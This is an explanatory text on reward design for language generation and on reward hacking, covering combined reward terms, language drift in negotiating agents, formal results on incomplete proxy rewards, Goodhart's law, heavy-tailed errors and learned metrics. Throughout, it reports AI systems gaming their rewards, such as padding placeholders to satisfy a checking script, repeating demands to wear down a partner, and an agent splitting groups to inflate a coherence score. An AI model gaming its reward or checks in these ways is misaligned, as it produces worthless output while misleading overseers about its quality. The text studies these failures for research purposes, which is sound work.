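The simplicity part of the reward combines a reading-grade formula, based on the length of sentences and words, with a measure of how common the new words are compared with the ones they replace. Each part rewards change only up to a target, which Laban and colleagues took from paragraphs simplified by professional editors at Newsela, an education company. Their first design set a target drop of four grade levels for every paragraph, but the Newsela data showed that easy paragraphs need a smaller drop, so they changed the formula.

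They also trained a version without the fluency terms, the one that chopped sentences into fragments. Standard automatic metrics mostly favoured it:

| Reward | BLEU | SARI | Easier by Lexile | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.526 | 0.709 | 72% | 0.64 |
| No fluency terms | 0.611 | 0.718 | 95% | 0.90 |

SARI is an overlap metric for simplification, and Lexile is a readability measure that was not part of the reward. A team that chose reward terms by these scores would have dropped the fluency term. The researchers noticed the problem by reading the output.

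### Task rewards and drift away from English

In some dialogue systems, the reward measured only whether the task succeeded. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents exchange messages to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, which added up to 10 for the full set. Its reward was the total value of the items it got, or zero if the agents didn't agree. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then trained with reinforcement learning.

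When both agents kept learning, their messages diverged from human language. The reward did not favour English over any other code that led to a deal. Facebook's own account of the work, *Deal or no deal*, describes this as the agents developing their own language for negotiating. To limit this divergence, the researchers froze one agent. They gave the other one maximum-likelihood update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. Its perplexity on people's messages then rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

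This kept the messages in English, but the agent learned to exploit its partner. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the frozen agent but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. The share of negotiations with people that ended in a deal also fell, from 76.5 to 67.3 percent. Agents trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The frozen agent often gave in, but people were more inclined to walk away with nothing.

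Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, set up a task that let them measure the drift. One model translated a French image caption into English, and another translated that English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German. The researchers then added a term for how probable the English was under a language model, and then another for how well the English matched the image.

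| Terms in the reward | BLEU of the English | BLEU of the German |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| German and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| German, language model and image | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the German reward alone, a caption about an old man in a black jacket became "a old teaching black watching on the table table table", with "table" repeated several more times. One model began writing "punk" for "child", in 15 of the 35 captions where the reference had "child". The German model, which was learning at the same time, could still translate such messages correctly.

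The language-model term brought back most of the grammar, but the model added strings of quotation marks, which are common in text used to train language models and rare in captions. The model also left out the colour of the jacket. The image term restored the colour and removed the quotation marks in that example. Even with all three terms, the English was further from the references than it had been before reinforcement learning. The researchers had also capped the length of the messages, because the model otherwise tended to repeat the same token. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) reports a similar result for image descriptions, where training on the task reward alone left no grammatical sentences.

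Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, proposed a curve that plots task reward against perplexity. During training they repeatedly recorded the task reward $R_i$ and the model's perplexity $p_i$ on human test dialogues. For each limit $x$ on perplexity, the curve gives the best reward reached within it:

$$y(x) = \max_{i:\; p_i < x} R_i.$$

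A good system reaches a high reward at a low perplexity. One study compared ordinary training, which adjusts the choice of every word, with a method that uses reinforcement learning to adjust only a code for what to say. The second method leaves the part that turns the code into words unchanged.

| Task and method | Perplexity, before and after | Task result, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, every word | 5.23, 8.23 | 3.75, 7.61 points |
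| Negotiation, code only | 5.35, 6.14 | 2.65, 7.27 points |
| Travel enquiries, every word | 3.98, 17.11 | 61.0%, 79.1% success |
| Travel enquiries, code only | 4.05, 5.22 | 57.4%, 79.2% success |

The two methods score equally well on the task result, but their language differs. The word-level negotiator learned to keep insisting on "hat" and "ball" because its simulated partner would eventually give in. The number of different replies it used across all the test scenarios fell from 109 to 5. The word-level travel assistant produced strings of placeholders for train numbers, places and days, which satisfied the script that checked whether it had supplied the requested information. Its BLEU score fell from 18.9 to 1.4.

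The curve makes the trade-off visible, but somebody still has to decide how much loss of language a better deal is worth.

### Sums, products and thresholds

How a designer combines the terms affects which failures are rewarded. For example, four invented summaries of the Mill Bridge article each have a coverage score and a fluency score between 0 and 1, which can be combined by a weighted sum or a threshold rule. The sum uses the *Summary Loop* weights of 5 for coverage and 1 for fluency. The threshold rule gives zero to any summary with fluency below 0.5 and otherwise uses the coverage score.

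| Summary | Coverage | Fluency | Weighted sum | Product | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible summary | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| List of key words | 1.0 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Vague but fluent sentence | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Fluent but false summary | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1.0 |

In the sum, the list of key words beats the sensible summary because its coverage pays for its lack of fluency. Reversing the weights would put the vague sentence first. The product and the threshold both prefer the sensible summary to either of these. All three rules give the highest score to the false summary, because neither term measures accuracy. A different way of combining terms can only help with faults that at least one term detects. (The next section covers the theory of missing terms.)

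Laban and colleagues chose a product for *Keep it Simple* because it drops sharply when any one term does. A product still allows trade-offs, since doubling one term makes up for halving another. Its terms must also never be negative, so log-probabilities like those in Li's coherence term would have to be rescaled first. And if nearly every output has some term at zero, nearly every reward is zero and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. This is less likely when the policy starts out writing reasonable text, as the one in *Keep it Simple* did.

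A threshold gives the same score to a near miss and a complete failure, and it gives no extra reward for exceeding the limit. That suits qualities where more isn't better, such as length. The limit can come from human examples. *Keep it Simple* accepts outputs between 0.6 and 1.5 times the length of the original, a range that includes 98 percent of the Newsela simplifications.

The guards in *Summary Loop* are terms in a sum, although they look like thresholds, so other terms can offset their penalty. Coverage has a weight of 5, so an extra 0.4 of coverage exactly cancels the 2-point penalty. *Keep it Simple* multiplies the reward by zero when an output breaks a guard rule, so no other term can compensate.

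### How designers chose the weights

Li and colleagues gave no reason for their weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The *Summary Loop* used weights of 5 and 1 in every experiment, so correctly filling one more blank in five adds as much reward as raising fluency from 0 to 1. Neither group reported asking readers whether they would accept such a trade-off. Lee and colleagues searched over a grid of possible weights, which is more systematic, but the result depends on the score used to compare the settings, which is also a proxy.

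A term's influence also depends on how much it varies between outputs, so its weight alone is a poor guide. Suppose two replies differ by 0.1 in coherence and by 2 in information flow. With Li's weights, coherence contributes 0.05 to the difference in reward and information flow contributes 0.5, although coherence has twice the weight.

In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) added weighted terms to a chatbot's word scores while it was writing, without retraining it. One term favoured rare words, to make replies more specific. In answer to someone studying law, a weight of 0 gave "That sounds like a lot of fun!" and a weight of 3 added the question "How long have you been studying?" At 7 the chatbot wrote that it had "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produced strings of rare words from several languages. The weight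 at which replies turned into nonsense differed between examples, so no single weight could make replies more specific in every case without turning some into nonsense.

See and colleagues also had people rate whole conversations under different settings. Better control of repetition, specificity and question-asking made the chatbot significantly more engaging. They concluded that a good conversation needs balance, since asking too few questions can seem self-centred and asking too many can seem nosy. A term that counts questions with a fixed weight can't represent this balance, because it is always highest with either the most questions or the fewest.

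Designers still add up hand-written terms, now often for tasks where a program can check the answer. For tool calling (writing requests to other software), *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) uses a format reward of 0 or 1, a correctness reward from −3 to 3, and a length reward that rises to a maximum of 1 when the model's reasoning reaches 512 words. A model could earn the length reward by padding its reasoning. For factual questions, *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) instead subtracts reward for excess length.

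Recent work has improved how training handles several rewards at once. Suppose that in a group of four outputs, only the first is correct and only the second and third have the right format. If each success earns 1 point, the first three outputs each total 1, and standard GRPO treats them alike. *GDPO* (2026), from NVIDIA, rescales each reward within the group before adding them. The correct output then gets about 0.73 and the two well-formatted ones about 0.42 each, because correctness was rarer. GDPO beat GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and coding. *LightningRL* (2026) uses the same idea to balance accuracy against speed. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) direct each reward to the tokens that its checker examined, which further improved results.

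These methods keep one reward from accidentally dominating another. But rescaling also sets the rewards' relative weights, because it makes a success count for more when fewer outputs in the group achieve it. How rare a success is depends on the current policy, not on how much users value it.

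## Why an incomplete reward fails under optimisation

Improving a reward's weights can't protect a quality the reward has no term for. Several groups have worked out mathematically what happens to such a quality when training raises everything else. Their results apply only to incomplete rewards, so it matters whether anyone could write a complete reward for text.

### Why the list of criteria stays incomplete

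Most requests have many good answers. If a summary has ten places where a writer could choose between two equally good wordings, there are 1,024 equally good versions. Nobody can list them all in a reward function, so the reward has to be based on features they have in common, such as word sequences, predictable wording or key facts. Each of these features has also turned up in some bad texts.

A summary's quality also depends on the reader. For a bus passenger, the best summary of the Mill Bridge article mentions the detour. An engineer would rather know about the cracked supports, and someone reading in July mostly wants to know whether the bridge has reopened. A formula whose only inputs are the article and the summary gives a summary the same score for all three readers.

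People also tend to notice some criteria only when a text violates them. Nobody listing ten key words would think to add that the repairs must not have caused the cracks. Laban and colleagues added their guard rules in response to individual failures, and developers still do this. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that was improving a system for sorting items into a hierarchy of groups. The agent found that it could raise the coherence score by making more and smaller groups, until the deepest levels held single items and the hierarchy was unusable. The developers then restricted the number of levels and added a measure of usability, but none of 15 runs met all three usability criteria at once, which suggested that the criteria conflicted.

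Economists have long studied a similar problem in contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts leave gaps because covering every case is impossible or too expensive, and that the parties often expect a third party, such as a court, to fill them later. No third party fills the gaps in a reward function during optimisation, so the optimiser follows the reward exactly as written.

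A reward learned from people has the same limit as one written by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures in bits how much a proxy reward reveals about the true one, and shows that this cannot exceed the information the designers supplied. A choice between two texts supplies at most one bit, so 100,000 choices supply at most 100,000 bits. Nobody knows how many bits a safe reward for text would need, and a model trained on a lot of human writing already contains some information about what people like.

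The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rewards as compressed versions of what people value. It calls reward hacking the inevitable consequence of optimising these rewards, which is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

### What happens to the omitted qualities

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a world by $L$ attributes that people value, $s = (s_1, \ldots, s_L)$. They make five assumptions:

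- The true reward $U(s)$ is continuous and increases with every attribute.
- Resources are limited. Only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ is continuous and also increases with every attribute, so more of anything uses up part of a budget.
- Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$.
- The proxy reward depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$, and increases continuously with each of those.
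- The optimiser continues until the proxy reward approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if there is none.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy reward, so the process would not have settled.

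This isn't always harmful, since the omitted attributes may matter little. A second theorem gives the exact condition for serious harm. For every level $u$, the set of possible states with a true reward of at least $u$ must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the true reward down to any level $u$, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

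Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the condition to hold. The paper defines the sensitivity of an attribute as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

the true reward gained per unit of budget spent on it. The set is compact if each attribute's sensitivity never increases and falls towards zero as the attribute grows, if $U$ and $C$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the cost of raising an attribute stays above some positive minimum.

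Suppose a writer has 100 words for a summary and uses $x$ of them for the main facts and the other $100 - x$ for the background that readers need to understand those facts. Let the true reward be $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100 - x}$ and the proxy only $\sqrt{x}$.

| Words on facts | Words on background | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 8.4 | 13.8 |
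| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward rises a little and then falls. A team that stopped at 50 words would have good evidence that its proxy worked.

### How well the conditions fit text

A length limit and a reader's limited attention both act as budgets, so the model applies well to qualities that compete for words, such as coverage and explanation. It applies less well to accuracy, because a true summary can be as short as a false one. For example, the summary "Council repairs to cracked bridge supports in May mean weeks of closure and a detour for buses" is true, contains all ten key words, and is one word shorter than the false summary C. Both get the full proxy score, so the reward doesn't push the policy towards either, and the result depends largely on which one the policy already tends to write.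 This may be why the *Summary Loop* system often contradicted its articles.

A policy can also have slack in its budget. For example, removing a repeated phrase frees words for other content, so a weak policy can improve on several qualities at once, including ones the reward omits. The theorem applies only once this slack is gone.

A reader's marks out of 10 can't go below zero, so "any level, however low" doesn't literally apply to them. The first theorem still applies where qualities compete, and a summary with no useful background is already a bad result.

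The last assumption, complete optimisation of a fixed proxy, is the least realistic, because training runs end and people revise their rewards. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the true reward can keep improving if the optimiser leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. It can also improve if people regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, as long as the optimiser wastes no resources and doesn't move too fast.

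Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, drop the assumption that the model optimises only the proxy. In their analysis, the model divides limited effort among qualities with diminishing returns, guided partly by the reward and partly by what the designer wants. They prove that the model never puts more effort into an unscored quality than the best allocation would, and normally puts in less. In the 100-word example, suppose the two influences are equally strong, and the reward gives facts their true weight and background none. The weight on background is then half the weight on facts, so the model writes 80 words on facts and 20 on background. The true reward is 13.4, about 5 percent below the maximum of 14.1.

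Wang and Huang describe reward hacking as "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug", but they prove a shortfall only relative to the best attainable result. A policy that started with 95 words on facts and 5 on background would have had a true reward of 12.0, so training would have improved it. They also claim that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever the reward overweights it. This is not always true, because a slightly overweighted quality can lose effort to a heavily overweighted one.

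### When the right ranking is not enough

An incomplete reward might still seem safe if it ranked every text correctly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show that it can still go wrong. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

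where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected rewards. In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every slight adjustment of that policy's probabilities. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set and neither is constant on it, they must rank all its policies in the same order. The set of all stochastic policies (those that choose their outputs at random) meets this condition.

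A case with three possible texts shows why.

| Text | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

The proxy ranks the texts in the same order as the true reward. A policy that writes C 70 percent of the time and A 30 percent has an expected reward of 0.7 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that always writes B has a proxy reward of 0.8 and a true reward of 0.5. Moving from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

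The same argument works for other numbers. Let B have a true reward $t$ and a proxy reward $p$, and let a mixed policy write C with probability $q$ and A otherwise, so that its expected reward is $q$ on both measures. If $p$ is larger than $t$, then for any $q$ between them, switching from the mixed policy to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If $p$ is smaller than $t$, switching from B to the mixed policy has the same effect. The pair of rewards is therefore unhackable only if $p = t$. The same applies to every further text, so the proxy must equal the true reward apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

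The proxy must therefore match the relative sizes of the gaps between texts' true scores, as well as their order. Readers gave Mill Bridge summaries A, B and C scores of 9, 5 and 2, so an unhackable proxy would have to score B exactly three sevenths of the way from C to A. A formula that counts words or matches is unlikely to do this for every possible summary.

The theorem guarantees that a harmful change exists, but training may never make it. In the three-text example, the first policy has a baseline of 0.7, so the policy-gradient update weights C by +0.3, B by +0.1 and A by −0.7. The update favours C most, and training run to completion ends with C, the best text on both measures. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable pair need not lead to hacking. The definition also counts a text with a low proxy reward and a high true reward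 as a problem, although optimising the proxy is unlikely to produce one.

The theorem also sets no minimum size for the harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives an upper limit on it. If the expected proxy and true rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, then choosing the policy with the highest proxy reward gives a true reward within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The factor of two arises because the proxy may underrate the best policy by up to $\varepsilon$ and overrate the chosen policy by up to $\varepsilon$.

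This limit is useful only if the error is small for every policy, including untested ones. With the human marks divided by 10, the key-word score is off by 0.3 for summary A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C. Its average error on the starting policy's output is only 0.26, but optimisation moves the policy towards C. The limit is then 1.6, which rules nothing out because scores run from 0 to 1.

### Smaller sets of policies

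Restricting the policies can make a proxy safe. If a policy must always write the same text for a given prompt, the only choices in the three-text example are A, B and C themselves, so a proxy that ranks them correctly is safe. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and differs from the true reward.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this result needs one more condition. Consider three policies that write C 20, 50 and 80 percent of the time and otherwise write A. Any non-constant reward ranks them either in that order or in exactly the reverse order. A non-constant proxy therefore either matches the true reward's ranking or reverses it, so no proxy can rank them differently and still be safe. The corrected theorem excludes sets like this, whose policies lie on a single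 line. It guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, which may not be the one a team is using.

When a team uses a score to choose among ten finished systems, the set is finite and the score may rank all ten correctly, as BLEU did with five Chinese–English systems. But the theorem applies to training that adjusts probabilities continuously, even if the policy stays close to its starting point, because even a small neighbourhood contains an open set of policies.

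Leaving a term out of a reward can be harmless. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above two clean rooms elsewhere. Their rule of thumb is that designers can omit details that together matter less than any single detail they include. Rewards for summaries often omit accuracy, which can matter more than everything else.

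### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure makes it diverge from the goal. These often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the score. Suppose the quality of a policy's outputs follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score equals the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The highest score among 100 outputs will be about 3.5 on average, but that output's quality will be only about 1.8, because on average half of a high score is error. Selecting by true quality would give about 2.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a score. In this example, though, the correction halves every score, so the same output still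 comes first.

Noise of this sort makes the score overstate quality, but it doesn't make quality fall. If scores and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, expected quality keeps rising in proportion to the score. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign case. The score gradually stops distinguishing between the best outputs, but their average quality still increases. A fall in quality like that of the ROUGE-trained summaries must have another cause.

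In extremal Goodhart, optimisation reaches outputs for which the usual relationship between reward and quality no longer holds. For example, more predictable sentences are usually more fluent, but the most predictable text repeats itself in a loop. Designers may have simplified the relationship after looking only at ordinary cases, or it may be different for unusual ones.

Causal Goodhart arises when a measure correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so length predicts quality, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.

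Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone who knows about the measure has different goals from the people who set it. A website owner who learns which key words a search engine counts can fill a page with them. Manheim and Garrabrant also include incentives that backfire, such as the supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. A summariser trained on key words fits this form poorly because it has no goals of its own, but a model that reasons about how to please its grader fits better.

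### Errors with heavy tails

Very large errors matter more than typical ones if they are common enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, with $V$ for the true reward and $X$ for the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{cx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

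A KL penalty may not prevent reward hacking. The penalty depends on the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ over outputs $y$ from the new policy $\pi$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the starting policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies do no better on it than the starting policy.

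Such a policy almost always behaves normally but occasionally writes a text with an enormous error. In the next table, the policy writes texts with an error above $x$ with probability $10/x$, which adds about 10 or more to the average proxy reward in every row. Such texts originally had probability $x^{-3}$ in the heavy-tailed case and $e^{-x}$ in the light-tailed case.

| Error above | New probability | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
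|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

When the errors are heavy-tailed, the same gain in proxy reward incurs a smaller and smaller penalty as the errors grow, whereas with light-tailed errors the penalty stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true reward rise without limit.

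Tests of two reward models, which learn to score text from choices between answers, used 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chatbot. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found none that could be exploited at a low KL divergence. Using the best one 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so heavy tails may still exist.

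Many hand-written scores are bounded, so their errors can't be heavy-tailed. BLEU and the key-word score, for example, always lie between 0 and 1, yet optimisation still exploits them. The positive theorem doesn't cover them because it also requires errors to be independent of quality, and in practice theirs probably aren't. Packing a summary with key words inflates its score and also makes it worse.

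Kwa and colleagues show how much this matters with an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution. Scores are exact for very good and very bad texts, but texts with a quality between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling texts with lucky errors, so selecting for them can't raise average quality above about 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but for normal errors it works out at 1.)

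Average quality can also fall almost to zero as the score rises. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm, and linked the difference to the tail of the error distribution. Majka and El-Mhamdi then studied a case in which large errors go with low quality. Average quality starts at 1, and for one setting of their formula it falls to about 0.14 among outputs that score above 10 and about 0.003 among those that score above 20. Among the cases their formula covers, lighter tails make quality fall faster, so the thickness of the tail alone doesn't predict the harm.

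### What a correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that Skalse and colleagues' definition rules out almost every useful proxy. They require only that the proxy and true rewards correlate positively over the starting policy's behaviour. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy lowers the true reward below that of the starting policy. In five test environments, including traffic control and chatbot training, the proxies met this requirement and unrestricted optimisation led to hacking. The chatbot experiment used a larger reward model's score as the true reward, and this score fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

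They also prove a guarantee. For a text generator that gets one reward per text, with starting policy $\pi_0$,

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right].$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in expected reward, each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the starting policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting policy. The new policy may only write texts that the starting policy could have written. If the proxy reward rises enough relative to the distance moved, the true reward must rise too.

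The original Mill Bridge policy doesn't qualify, because the false summary C is common enough to make the correlation −0.42. If the policy instead starts with probabilities of 66 percent for A, 33 percent for B and 1 percent for C, the correlation is 0.51 and the average human mark is 7.6. The table shows the results of optimising the proxy by a small step and of optimising it completely.

| Policy | A | B | C | Guaranteed change in human mark | Actual change |
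|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small step | 81% | 15% | 4% | at least +0.25 | +0.51 |
| Complete optimisation | 0% | 0% | 100% | no worse than −7.0 | −5.6 |

The small step makes the false summary four times as common, but it improves the average because the policy also moves from B to A. Complete optimisation moves the policy so far from its starting point that the guarantee no longer applies. To keep the policy within the range where it does apply, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty of $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward. With a penalty based on $\chi^2$, the chatbot's true reward reached 16.94, slightly above its starting value.

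The guarantee depends on knowing $r$, which designers have to estimate from a sample of texts that people have marked carefully. The sample can easily miss rare texts that would change the correlation a great deal. A sample of 50 summaries from this policy has a 61 percent chance of containing no copy of C. If it contains only A and B, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, and the formula sets the penalty to zero.

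## Scorers trained on human quality ratings

Most of the rewards described so far are hand-written formulas. Around 2020, translation researchers began to replace them with learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings. A learned metric can pick up criteria that nobody would think to list, and the leading ones agree with human judges better than BLEU does. But an optimiser can produce text unlike any that people have rated.

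### How a learned metric works

Many of the ratings come from WMT, an annual conference with translation competitions. In one rating method, direct assessment, raters give each translation an overall score. In another, MQM (multidimensional quality metrics), experts mark each error and its severity, and the errors add up to a score from 0 (flawless) to 25 (very bad).

A learned metric is a neural network $f_\phi$ that takes a source sentence $x_i$, a translation $y_i$ and usually a reference $r_i$, and returns a number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to bring that number close to the human rating $h_i$, typically by minimising the squared error over $N$ rated translations:

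$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(f_\phi(x_i, y_i, r_i) - h_i\big)^2.$$

The best-known learned metrics start from pretrained language models. BLEURT starts from BERT and compares the translation with the reference, without using the source. COMET starts from XLM-R, which covers many languages. It turns the source, the translation and the reference into separate vectors and computes a score from their combination. Google's MetricX starts from mT5, which covers 101 languages.

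These starting models give words with similar meanings similar vectors. A learned metric can therefore treat "shut" as a good match for "close" and "paint" as a mistake, whereas BLEU gave both versions of the bridge sentence a score of 48.

Quality estimation means scoring a translation without a reference, using only the source and the translation itself. COMETKiwi, one of the rewards in *MT-R1-Zero*, works this way, and recent versions of MetricX work with or without a reference. This approach lets developers train a translation model on text that nobody has translated, but the scorer has no human translation to compare the output with.

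### What a test on held-out ratings misses

Developers test a learned metric on held-out ratings, but these usually cover the same kinds of text as the training data. The metric's accuracy on them gives almost no information about outputs that only an optimiser would produce, and the same is true of BLEU's correlation with human judgement.

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar et al., 2022) demonstrated this with Sudoku, where a computer can check the true reward exactly. A completed grid has 81 digits and is valid if no row, column or three-by-three box contains the same digit twice. The policy received the first 36 to 80 digits of a valid grid and had to write the rest. Its reward was a trained classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid. In each of three experiments, the researchers put a different fault into the classifier's training data.

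| Fault in the training data | Classifier's test accuracy | Policy's reward | Grids actually valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few invalid grids labelled valid | 99.3% | above 0.8 | under 15% |
| One feature nearly always gives the answer | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
| Most kinds of grid missing | 96.5% | above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first experiment, the data contained 500,000 grids labelled valid and 500,000 labelled invalid. Of those labelled valid, 500 were actually invalid, or 0.05 percent of all the data. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. This imitates raters who consistently misjudge one unusual kind of text. The classifier accepted all 1,000 new invalid grids that ended in 7. During reinforcement learning, the share of the policy's grids that ended in 7 rose to about 85 percent.

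A policy trained by maximum likelihood on the same 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the mislabelled ones, got 74.7 percent right. Imitation reproduces a labelling error about as often as it occurs in the data, which here was once in a thousand examples, whereas reinforcement learning made the error the policy's usual output.

In the second experiment, all the labels were correct. Every valid grid has nine different digits in its last row, and 99.9 percent of the invalid grids in the data had a repeat there, so the classifier could reject them on that basis alone and do very well on the test while ignoring most of the other rows, columns and boxes. The policy soon learned to avoid repeats in the last row. Grids without a repeat there earned an average reward of 0.98, but 93 percent of them were invalid.

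In the third experiment, every grid in the data ended in 1. The classifier accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but 659 of 1,000 that ended in another digit.

The researchers designed these faults to be easy to exploit, and they chose the KL penalty to maximize proxy reward. The experiments therefore show that a policy can hack a very accurate scorer, but not how often this happens in practice.

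### The same faults in real ratings

Pang and colleagues also found faults in real data. They used MQM ratings of Chinese–English translations to train a scorer that estimated whether each token was free of errors, then trained a translator using those estimates as the reward. In the ratings, 98.3 percent of ellipses ("...") were outside any marked error. As training went on, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters. The translator's BLEU score never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for the maximum-likelihood model.

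In another run, the translator overused the word "conduct", which made up 0.01 percent of the rated tokens. Raters had found no error in about 95 percent of its occurrences. The translator rendered a sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus as saying that they "have been able to conduct the evidence". A further run often produced "in accordance with". These words were probably fine where the raters saw them, but that does not mean they fit in other sentences, and the reward did not distinguish between the two cases.

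Two further experiments involved kinds of text that were missing from the scorers' training data. In one, a summariser had to write a summary consistent with every article in a group, and a classifier trained to judge consistency supplied the reward. The shortest summary in the classifier's data had 7 tokens. After the summariser was trained on this reward, more than 90 percent of its summaries had 2 tokens or fewer. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the missing short examples, but they also note that a nearly empty summary is arguably consistent with any article. Even a perfect judge of consistency might accept one, so the reward also needed to measure how much of the articles' content the summary covered.

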